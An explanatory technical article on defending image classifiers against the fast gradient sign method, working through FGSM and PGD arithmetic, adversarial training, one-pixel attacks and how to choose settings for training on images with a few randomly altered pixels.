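# Training image classifiers on randomly altered pixels as a defence against the fast gradient sign method

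## The gradient-sign attack and the idea of training on randomly altered pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes a person can hardly notice could make deep image classifiers mislabel images they had classified correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced a year later, produces such images with one gradient computation. Random few-pixel training is a simple proposed defence, intended to make a classifier harder for FGSM to fool. A program picks a few pixels at random in each training image, gives them random new values, keeps the label unchanged and trains the classifier as usual.

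### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network passes the list through its layers, multiplying by weights, and outputs a probability for each label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability.

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This is near 0 when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel while the weights are held fixed. These derivatives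 form the input gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply.

Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's top label changes. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest such point, which *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes as the size of the smallest change that gives the image a different label. The paper estimated tiny margins for undefended networks of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, one network's average margin was about 2.3% of the image's length as a vector. For GoogLeNet on the much larger ImageNet photographs, it was about 0.2%. Adversarial training, explained below, has since made it much harder to push images across the boundary.

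### FGSM by hand

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the attack its formula:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, ∇L is the input gradient and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The sign function reduces each gradient entry to its direction, +1 or −1, so the attack changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

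A toy classifier with four pixels and two labels, A and B, illustrates the attack. Its score is s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄. The classifier answers A when s is positive and B when it is negative, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input image is x = (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), whose correct label is A, and ε = 0.1.

1. The score is 1.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5. The probability of A is 0.62, so the classifier is right, and the loss is 0.47.
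2. The input gradient is −(1 − 0.62) times the weights, or roughly (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38, 0.76).
3. Its signs are (−, +, −, +).
4. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in those directions gives x' = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5).
5. The new score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.3. The probability of A falls to 0.43, the loss rises to 0.85 and the answer flips to B.

The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8). Since the score started at 0.5, any ε above 0.5/8 = 0.0625 would have made it negative, so 0.0625 is this image's margin, measured by the largest change to any pixel. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one, so no other change of at most ε per pixel lowers the score more.

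Real images have many more pixels, which helps the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score can shift by ε·m·n, so the total effect grows with the size of the image while the change to each pixel stays at ε. When they trained a linear classifier of this kind to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, it misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and at the same ε a deeper network from 2014 misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits.

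Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so implementations clip the altered image to that range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) call this the white-box setting in *Adversarial Examples*, and they assume that the attacker acts only after training.

### Three ways to measure a change

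Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common measures of a perturbation's size. The L0 size is the number of values that changed, though for colour images they count a whole pixel as one change if any of its three colour values changed. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. FGSM keeps the perturbation within an L∞ limit.

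The toy image shows how far the three can disagree. Raising only the second pixel from 0.2 to 0.4 also flips the answer:

| Change to (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) | L0 | L2 | L∞ | New score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | B |
| Second pixel to 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | B |
| Third pixel to 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | A |

FGSM slightly changes every pixel whose gradient isn't exactly zero, while a few-pixel change may alter those few pixels a lot. On a full-size digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, FGSM with ε = 0.1 has an L2 size of 2.8, and switching ten pixels from black to white has an L2 size of 3.2. The two changes are about equally large by that measure, but if all weights have the same magnitude m, FGSM shifts a linear score by 78.4m, and the ten pixels shift it by at most 10m.

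The change in the last row of the table is the largest of the three by L2 and L∞, but it pushes the image further into class A. No value of the third pixel can take this image across the boundary, so even a large change to that pixel does not help an attacker.

### Stronger attacks, and training against them

FGSM takes a single step. Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers built it for speed and that it does not look for the smallest change that works. On CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM needed perturbations four to five times as long as their own iterative method did. For FGSM, they used the smallest ε that changed the predicted class of 90% of images. So an image can survive FGSM at some ε even though a much smaller perturbation might cause an error.

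Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look harder. It repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size α, recomputing the gradient at each new position:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)))

The projection Π resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest value within that limit. On the toy classifier, PGD is no stronger than the single-step attack because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the signs change as the image is altered, and PGD can adjust its steps accordingly.

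Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) turned PGD into a defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial training attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then trains on the attacked images with their correct labels. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the correct label and the maximum is over every perturbation δ within the limit. Each training image becomes the centre of a small box, and the decision boundary has to go around the whole box. They argued that such a boundary is more complicated than one that only separates the points, and found that small networks could fail to learn it.

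Results of this kind need two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack at a stated ε. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, an ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 99.2% and a robust accuracy of 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, about 0.03, their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% clean, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look more robust than it was.

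FGSM is now considered a weaker attack than it once was. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) describes it as a simple attack that various methods can defend against, but that is still useful for examining how robust an architecture is without any defence. Stopping only FGSM is therefore a modest achievement by current standards.

### The proposal and its appeal

Random few-pixel training replaces the attacked images with ones in which a few randomly chosen pixels are damaged. The rationale is that an ordinary network can rely on the exact values of particular pixels, because those values are always intact in its training images. If different pixels are damaged each time, relying on particular ones no longer helps the network classify the images. Training should then favour features spread over many pixels, and the score should depend less on any one of them. FGSM works by nudging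 pixel values, so it should have less effect on the score.

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes a family of defences based on similar reasoning. They treat an adversarial perturbation as noise and add random components to the model or its input. The review says these methods show improved robustness but typically lack theoretical guarantees. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a closely related method, which overwrites some units near the input with random values during training to make the network more robust to small perturbations. This method alters hidden units rather than pixels. No published study seems to have tested the exact few-pixel method against FGSM.

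Much of the appeal of training on randomly altered pixels is that it needs no gradients beyond those of normal training, and overwriting a few numbers per image takes almost no computation. PGD training takes far more, because seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for every batch. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that it often takes ten times as much computation as standard training. The saving is smaller compared with a later, faster form of adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that FGSM training from a random starting point took six minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, at the same ε of 8/255, which is probably feasible for anyone who can train a classifier.

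Training on randomly altered pixels also does not depend on a particular attack. Such dependence is a concern with FGSM training in its original form, where each attack starts from the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Random changes cannot cause that specific failure because no attack is involved, but for the same reason they are not aimed in the directions an attacker would choose.

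The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. In 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet accuracy on them was still 51%. Perturbations computed for the specific network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

### A pixel found by search and a pixel drawn at random

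Much of the interest in few-pixel changes comes from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which showed that altering a single pixel could change the label a network gives to many images. The attack limits L0 to one pixel and lets that pixel take any colour. It searches by differential evolution, a form of evolutionary search that does not use gradients. It keeps 400 candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour, combines them into new candidates, and retains whichever score better, for up to 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10 test images that the networks had classified correctly, it fooled three networks of the time in 23% to 35% of cases. For two of those networks, the paper also lists results for FGSM, which changed all 1,024 pixels and succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

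It is tempting to conclude that if one pixel can fool a network, training on altered pixels should protect it. But the pixel in the attack is the winner of a long search. Su and colleagues ran the comparison with random pixels themselves, on a noisier version of the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Network (2017) | Fooled by searched pixel | Fooled by random pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% |
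| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

Even the right-hand column overstates the effect of a random pixel change, because it shows the best of many tries on each image. (The paper mentions both 100 tries per image and a budget of 80,000 evaluations.) Random few-pixel training draws only once each time it uses an image, so most of its draws will be harmless, like the third pixel in the toy example.

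Later work has not shown that robustness to one-pixel attacks carries over to FGSM. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that differential evolution is still the dominant method and that the field relies too heavily on toy benchmarks. They also note that single pixels matter more in low-resolution images, where each one carries more of the content. So even if training on images with a few randomly altered pixels protected against one-pixel attacks, that would be weak evidence that it protects against FGSM.

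Someone who wants to try the defence anyway must choose how many pixels to change, what values to give them, and what share of the images to alter. They also need a rough idea of how far random changes can move a decision boundary in the directions that FGSM uses. They should know what the existing experiments measured and how close each one comes to this recipe. If robust accuracy under FGSM does go up, they need a way to check whether the margin has grown or the input gradient has merely stopped pointing towards errors that are still there.

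## Making the altered images: how many pixels, which values, how often

Random few-pixel training needs only a short function between the stored images and the network. The function works on pixel values from 0 to 1 and runs every time training uses an image:

1. With probability q, alter the image. Otherwise pass it on unchanged.
2. Draw k different pixel positions at random.
3. Draw a new value for each position, or three values for a colour pixel.
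4. Clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
5. Keep the original label.
6. Normalise the image if the network expects it, and add it to the batch.

Cropping and resizing should come before step 1, because resizing blends an altered pixel with its neighbours. The steps don't specify the values of q and k, the source of the new pixel values, or whether the program makes new random draws in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Without direct tests against FGSM, the reasons for choosing among these settings come from related recipes and arithmetic.

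### Matching the length of an FGSM perturbation

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. FGSM at ε = 8/255 changes each value by 0.0314, so the perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Shifting all three channels of four pixels by 0.5 changes only 12 values but has nearly the same L2 norm, √(12 × 0.25), or about 1.73. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical L2 norm of σ × √3,072, so σ ≈ 0.031 also gives about the same norm.

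MNIST digits have 784 pixels, and experimenters usually attack them with a large ε. At ε = 0.25, FGSM changes each pixel by 0.25, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.25 × √784 = 7.

| Image | Change | Values changed | Largest change | L2 size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four pixels shifted by 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
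| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.031 | 3,072 | about 0.1 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 |
| MNIST | 49 pixels switched between black and white | 49 | 1 | 7.0 |
| MNIST | 196 pixels shifted by 0.5 | 196 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 784 | about 0.8 | 7.0 |

Matching the length of the attack's perturbation takes many more pixels on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, four pixels are enough, or 0.4% of the image. On MNIST, four fully switched pixels have a length of only 2, and matching the attack takes 49, or 6% of the image.

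These lengths don't account for direction or clipping. Clipping matters most on MNIST because most of a digit image is black background, and neither FGSM nor random noise can make a black pixel darker.

### Which values to write

Salt-and-pepper noise sets pixels to black or white. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) define it with one probability, p. Each pixel turns black with probability p/2, white with probability p/2, and otherwise keeps its value. The number of altered pixels therefore varies from image to image. In a 1,024-pixel image with p = 4/1,024, the average is four, but about 2% of images would have no altered pixels. Choosing exactly k pixels at random in each image avoids this.

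The last column shows how far each option moves a pixel, assuming the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values in real photographs aren't spread that evenly, so it is only a rough guide.

| New value | Mean squared change per value | Whole pixels needed to match FGSM on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or white at random | 1/3 | 3 |
| Always black | 1/3 | 3 |
| Shift of 0.5 in a direction that has room | 1/4 | 4 |
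| Shift of 0.5 in a random direction, then clipped | 1/6 | 6 |
| Random colour | 1/6 | 6 |
| Always mid-grey | 1/12 | 12 |

Setting random pixels to black or white gives the largest change per pixel, and most image libraries can do it. This suits MNIST poorly because half of the draws on a black background leave a black pixel black, so changing 49 pixels takes about 98 draws.

Replacing a pixel with a random colour is closest to the original proposal. This gives the network no fixed value that it could learn to recognise as damage, though some random colours are close to the old one and change the pixel little. Shifting the pixel's values by a fixed size s gives the best control over the length of the change, provided the program picks a direction that keeps them in range. Such a direction always exists when s = 0.5. If the program picks a direction without checking and clips the result,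 the length of a four-pixel change at this s falls from 1.73 to about 1.41 on average.

The colour produced by setting a dropped pixel to 0 depends on how the image is scaled. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, scaled images from −1 to 1 and multiplied the dropped values by 0, which turned them mid-grey. The pixel-dropping function in Albumentations, a Python library for altering training images, also writes 0 by default, which is black in an image scaled from 0 to 1. The function can use a random value instead. Albumentations describes this value as sampled "for each application", so users should check whether all the dropped pixels in one image get the same colour.

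The program can also copy a value from elsewhere in the image. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) overwrite a random pixel with another from a small square window around it. They do this at classification, not during training, and smooth the image after copying. Copying keeps the colours plausible, but neighbouring pixels are often alike, so many copies change almost nothing. A wider window makes bigger changes. With 100 copies per image, accuracy on clean images that the network had originally classified correctly fell from 98.6% at a window setting of 5 to 94.4% at 100. In their tests on attacked images, copying a random neighbour worked better than using the window's minimum, maximum or mean.

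Colour images also require a choice between altering whole pixels and altering single channels. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper* alters the same positions in all three channels, so altered pixels become black or white. Hosseini and colleagues chose positions separately for each channel, which produces strongly coloured specks and spreads the same number of changes over more positions. At a drop rate of 90%, both methods keep about 307 of the 3,072 values, but choosing positions separately leaves at least one channel intact at about 277 of the 1,024 positions, compared with 102 for whole pixels. FGSM also treats the channels separately, which is an argument for single-channel changes, but no experiment seems to have compared the two methods as defences against it.

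### How many pixels

Published recipes and library defaults alter many more than four pixels, so findings from these recipes concern much heavier damage. Albumentations alters 1% to 6% of pixels by default, or roughly 10 to 61 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. NRTK's *SaltAndPepperNoisePerturber*, part of a toolkit for testing image models, alters 5%. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tried 5%, 10% and 20%, and *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 40%. On the even-spread assumption, salt-and-pepper noise has a length of about 7 at 5% and about 20 at 40%, which is roughly four to twelve times the length of FGSM at 8/255.

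Ordinary networks tolerate light damage well. Prakash and colleagues worked with photographs of 299 × 299 pixels and counted how many clean images stayed correct after copying:

| Pixels overwritten | Share of the image | Still correct (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 80.3% |

The paper also claims that changing 1% of the pixels does not alter the classification of a clean image. This slightly overstates the result, since about one image in twenty was misclassified at 1,000 pixels.

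The number of altered pixels can vary between images. Hosseini and colleagues drew a new drop rate between 0 and 1 for each training image. On test images with 90% of values missing, their network scored 83.0%, against 81.1% for one trained only at 90%. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found the opposite with dense noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. One well-chosen noise size was enough, and mixing several sizes reduced accuracy on blur, weather and other corruptions that weren't noise. Their best σ was 0.5, about sixteen times the usual FGSM ε of 8/255, and they call the noise size a crucial setting. Neither experiment covers one to ten pixels, so someone using this recipe would have to try several values of k.

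### How often, and how many clean images

If the pixels to alter are drawn again in each epoch, the same photograph is altered in different places each time. At k = 4, over 100 epochs, about a third of the positions in a CIFAR-10 image are altered at least once. With a fixed set of altered images, only four pixels per image are ever altered, and a network large enough to memorise its training images can memorise those four as well. Hosseini and colleagues drew a new mask for every image in every epoch. Liu and colleagues built their noisy images once, because they were entering a competition that let them change the dataset but not the training process. Without such a constraint, drawing new pixels each epoch takes almost no extra computation and seems clearly better.

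Software can produce fixed noise by accident. NRTK has a setting that resets the random number generator after every call, which is useful for repeatable tests. During training, this setting would alter the same positions in every image of a given size, and the network could learn to ignore them. The training curves would look excellent, and accuracy would drop only on validation images altered with a different seed.

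Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of each batch to protect accuracy on clean images, and the Albumentations pixel-dropping function alters each image with probability 0.5 by default. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues varied the share of noisy images in the training set from 0% to 100%. With salt-and-pepper noise, making 10% of the training images noisy was enough to achieve most of the gain on equally noisy test images. They did not test FGSM, so the 10% figure may not apply to it.

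A program can also keep all the original images and add altered copies. The Gaussian noise function described by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, can either do this or add noise to the existing images, and it does not change the labels. Adding one altered copy per image doubles the length of an epoch, so the comparison network should train for twice as many epochs. Otherwise, the effect of the extra training could be mistaken for an effect of the noise.

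### What goes wrong, and how it shows in the training record

A training program normally logs loss and accuracy on the training images and on a held-out validation set after each epoch. As a baseline, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reaches training accuracy above 99% after about 100 epochs, with validation accuracy settling near 93% and validation loss near 0.25. It also helps to log accuracy on freshly altered validation images.

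Altering too many pixels can make an image's label impossible to recover, especially if the image is small. Hosseini and colleagues' network classified 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly even with 90% of the values in each image missing, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on whole images. But when the drop rate is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, about one image in a hundred keeps fewer than 31 of its 3,072 values, and the network can do little more than guess its label. When too many pixels are altered, training loss on the altered images levels off well above the baseline, and more epochs don't lower it. Ordinary noise training can look similar, so it helps to plot the loss against the number of altered pixels and inspect the worst images by eye.

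Altering too few pixels produces training curves that look normal but match the baseline to within the spread of repeated runs. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues ran each setting ten times, which is enough to see that spread. A quick test before training is to run altered images through an ordinary trained network. With 20% salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy fell to about 25% in the 2026 experiments, so training had plenty to correct. If neither accuracy nor loss changes, the altered images are nearly the same as clean ones for training, and a larger k or stronger values are worth trying.

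Salt-and-pepper noise usually lowers clean accuracy only modestly. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues measured about 92% at a density of 5% and about 91% at 20%, even when they altered much of the training set. Liu and colleagues altered every training image at a density of 40%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.4% on one network and to 97.5% on another. The 99.2% is unusually high for CIFAR-10, so the competition's clean test images were probably an easy selection, and the true drop may be larger. Clean loss is a more sensitive measure than clean accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, it generally rose with the share of noisy images while accuracy remained relatively stable. If clean validation loss rises above the baseline, the obvious remedy is to lower q or k.

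The most awkward failure is a mismatch with input normalisation. Many networks take inputs that have been normalised by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. With an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25, for example, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2. If the salt-and-pepper function runs after this step and writes 0 and 1, it produces mid-grey and light grey. A shift of 0.5 after normalisation is only 0.125 on the original scale, so the length of the four-pixel change drops from 1.73 to 0.43. The record then looks as it does when too few pixels are altered. Clipping normalised images to the range 0 to 1 does more damage, because it turns every dark area mid-grey. Accuracy on clean validation images falls because those images keep their full range.

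Library defaults can cause the mismatch even when the order is right. In NVIDIA's DALI, a library for loading and preparing data, the default value for pepper is −1.0 when images use floating-point numbers. On a 0-to-1 image this is darker than black, a value that no real image contains and that a network could easily learn to spot. In scikit-image 0.17.2, the *random_noise* function treats an image as signed if it contains any negative values, according to its documentation. It would treat a normalised image this way, and the default clipping to between −1 and 1 would cut off the image's darkest and brightest parts.

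Accuracy on altered validation images can't reveal such errors if the same faulty function altered those images. Nicolae and colleagues' toolbox avoids part of the problem by placing normalisation inside the classifier, so the altered images and FGSM's ε can both stay on the 0-to-1 scale. Otherwise, the simplest safeguard is to convert one batch back to that scale before training and measure the changes. For four pixels shifted by 0.5, the program should report values between 0 and 1, four changed pixels per altered image, a largest change of 0.5 and an L2 size of 1.73.

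## What random pixel changes can do to the decision boundary

Random pixel changes don't use the network's gradient, but training on them can still alter it. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for small pixel changes, and a few simple classifiers show when it helps against FGSM.

### Random changes as a penalty on steep slopes

Suppose a program visits every value in an image and, with probability p, shifts it up or down by s, choosing each direction equally often. Let δ be the whole change. If δ is small, the loss on the altered image is roughly

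L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of pixel values. It measures how fast the input gradient changes as the image changes. Over many random draws, the middle term averages to zero because upward and downward shifts cancel. In the last term, the products of changes to two different values cancel as well. Only the squares survive, and each averages p·s². That leaves

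average loss ≈ L(x) + (p·s²/2)·trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Training on altered images therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a charge for curvature.

Christopher Bishop's 1995 paper *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* showed that training with small noise amounts to adding a penalty on the network's slope. For the logarithmic loss, this is easiest to see when the network's probabilities match how often each label is correct. The trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input, which determines the size of the penalty, then equals the squared L2 norm of the input gradient when both are averaged over the labels, so training with noise penalises steep gradients.

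FGSM raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. The L1 norm is at most √n times the L2 norm, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If noise training halves every entry of the gradient, both norms halve and FGSM adds about half as much to the loss, which is the best theoretical argument for the defence.

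The gradient can shrink without the margin growing. In the four-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM, the score was 0.5 and the attack lowered it by 0.8. Halving all the weights halves both the score and its gradient. The attack then lowers the score from 0.25 to −0.15, so the predicted class still changes. A smaller gradient can also be a sign of gradient masking.

The penalty also shrinks as training succeeds. For a linear classifier with two labels, the trace is P(1 − P) times the sum of the squared weights, where P is the probability of the correct label. P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.001 at P = 0.999. Once a network has become very confident on its training images, the penalty for steep slopes at those images is almost zero.

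Replacing pixels with random colours instead of shifting their values changes the calculation slightly. A random colour is mid-grey on average, so the altered images have slightly less contrast on average and the middle term doesn't vanish completely. With four altered pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, the average change is at most 0.002 per value.

### Why the formula is doubtful for a few large changes

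The penalty depends on p and s only through p·s². Altering four of 1,024 pixels by 0.5 gives p·s² = 0.00098, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.031 has the same variance. The formula therefore predicts that sparse and dense noise of equal variance have the same effect, which is hard to believe of a deep network.

A shift of 0.5 is about sixteen times FGSM's usual ε of 8/255, so an approximation based on slopes and curvature at the original image may be poor for a change that large. The next terms that don't average to zero involve fourth powers of the changes. For a single value, the average fourth power is about 85 times larger for the four-pixel change than for Gaussian noise of the same variance, so these terms may dominate for sparse noise even when they are safe to ignore for dense noise.

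Suppose a network's score changes with slope a as one pixel shifts by up to 0.05, then stays flat for larger shifts. FGSM moves the pixel by 0.031, so the score changes by 0.031a. A random shift of 0.5 changes the score by only 0.05a, as if the slope were 0.1a. Training on large shifts would therefore make this network seem much less sensitive to small shifts than it is.

A network could also learn to ignore isolated specks. A median filter does this by replacing each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it. Four scattered specks leave those medians almost unchanged. If FGSM brightens a whole patch by 0.031, the medians in the patch also rise by 0.031, so the filter offers no protection. Training may not produce such a filter, but a network that learned one would satisfy the training objective and remain just as vulnerable to FGSM.

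### A linear classifier with equal weights

Linear classifiers avoid the problem of large changes because their slope is the same everywhere. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, each either w or −w, FGSM at ε = 8/255 shifts its score by 3,072 × 0.0314 × w, or about 96w, because it moves every input value in the harmful direction.

Now shift four random pixels by 0.5, choosing the direction separately for each colour channel. Twelve values change, and each adds or subtracts 0.5w. Most of these contributions cancel, so the typical total is 0.5 × √12 × w, or about 1.7w. The maximum is 6w, and a draw in which all twelve shifts do harm comes up once in 4,096. (If the three channels of a pixel always move together and their weights share a sign, the typical total rises to 3w.)

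Both perturbations have an L2 size of about 1.7, but FGSM moves the score about 56 times as far as a typical four-pixel change and 16 times as far as the worst one.

### One value or the average of all

The original intuition was that damaging random pixels would teach a network to rely on many pixels rather than a few. In a made-up task, every value in an image of class A is 0.6 and every value in an image of class B is 0.4, so any single value identifies the class. One classifier subtracts 0.5 from the first value, and another subtracts 0.5 from the average of all 3,072 values. Both give an image of class A a score of 0.1.

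| Measure | One value | Average of all values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of squared weights, which noise training penalises | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Sum of absolute weights, which FGSM exploits | 1 | 1 |
| Typical score change under Gaussian noise, σ = 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.0006 |
| Fewest changed values that reach the boundary | 1 | 512 |
| L2 margin | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| L∞ margin | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The noise penalty is 3,072 times smaller for the classifier that uses the average, so training with noise strongly favours it. This classifier is also far safer against an attacker who can change only a few values or who has a limited L2 budget. It is no safer against FGSM, which can defeat both classifiers by lowering every value by just over 0.1.

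The amount of noise determines how strongly training pushes the classifier towards the average. Changing four pixels alters the one value that matters in 0.4% of draws, and half of those changes move it the wrong way, so the fragile classifier would be wrong on only about 0.2% of the altered images.

Noise training can leave a classifier relying on a feature that FGSM easily destroys. In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) describe a task of telling vertical stripes from horizontal ones, where every pixel is very slightly brighter in the vertical-stripe images and slightly darker in the horizontal-stripe ones. A linear classifier can get every image right from this brightness difference alone, without detecting the stripes. Suppose the difference is 0.01 in each direction and each image has 3,072 values. Altering four pixels, or twelve values, by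 0.5 per value moves the average brightness by at most 0.002, so training on such changes would never expose the weakness. FGSM reverses the answer by moving every value by slightly more than 0.01.

The defence has a better chance when the network gives weight to pixels that carry no information, as it might after memorising chance patterns in a small training set. Suppose 100 useful values have weights of size 1 and the other 2,972 have useless weights of size 0.1. The absolute weights add up to about 397, so FGSM at 8/255 can shift the score by 12.5. Noise in training raises the loss when the useless weights are present, and removing them doesn't harm clean accuracy. Without them, FGSM can shift the score by at most 3.1. A real network could resemble any of these cases, and we can't tell which from the algebra.

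### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations are clearly distinct, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) worked out the size of the gap between the two for classifiers in general.

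For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it. A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest successful attack to change the label. That factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the ImageNet networks tested.

They also considered perturbations that are partly random, where an attacker finds the shortest harmful perturbation within a set of m randomly chosen directions. This perturbation needs to be about √(d/m) times as long as that of an unrestricted attack. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10.

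The same rule holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. The 2016 theorem measures curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A flatter boundary allows a larger ball. The condition is strict for purely random noise. On CIFAR-10, the ball's radius must be more than 15,000 times the margin.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks of the time, with 1,000 images and random directions for each. Even when m was 1% of d, the ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.04 and 1.10, where 1 would be an exact match. Individual ratios varied more on small images, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on handwritten digits compared with 0.06 to 0.08 on ImageNet. The rule worked well in these tests, but in all of them the attacker still had some choice of direction.

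Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that perturbations with an L2 size of 0.1 could fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. Based on the factors above, random noise would need a length of roughly 5.5 to reach the boundary from an image with a margin of 0.1. The four-pixel change has a length of 1.73, about a third of that.

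Choosing the new values adversarially would make a large difference, even at random positions. Four pixels contain twelve values, and √(3,072/12) is 16, so an attacker would need a perturbation of length about 1.6, which changing four pixels can just achieve. This estimate assumes that the score stays linear over shifts of 0.5 and that the gradient is spread fairly evenly over the image. Still, it shows how much of its potential the recipe loses by drawing the values at random.

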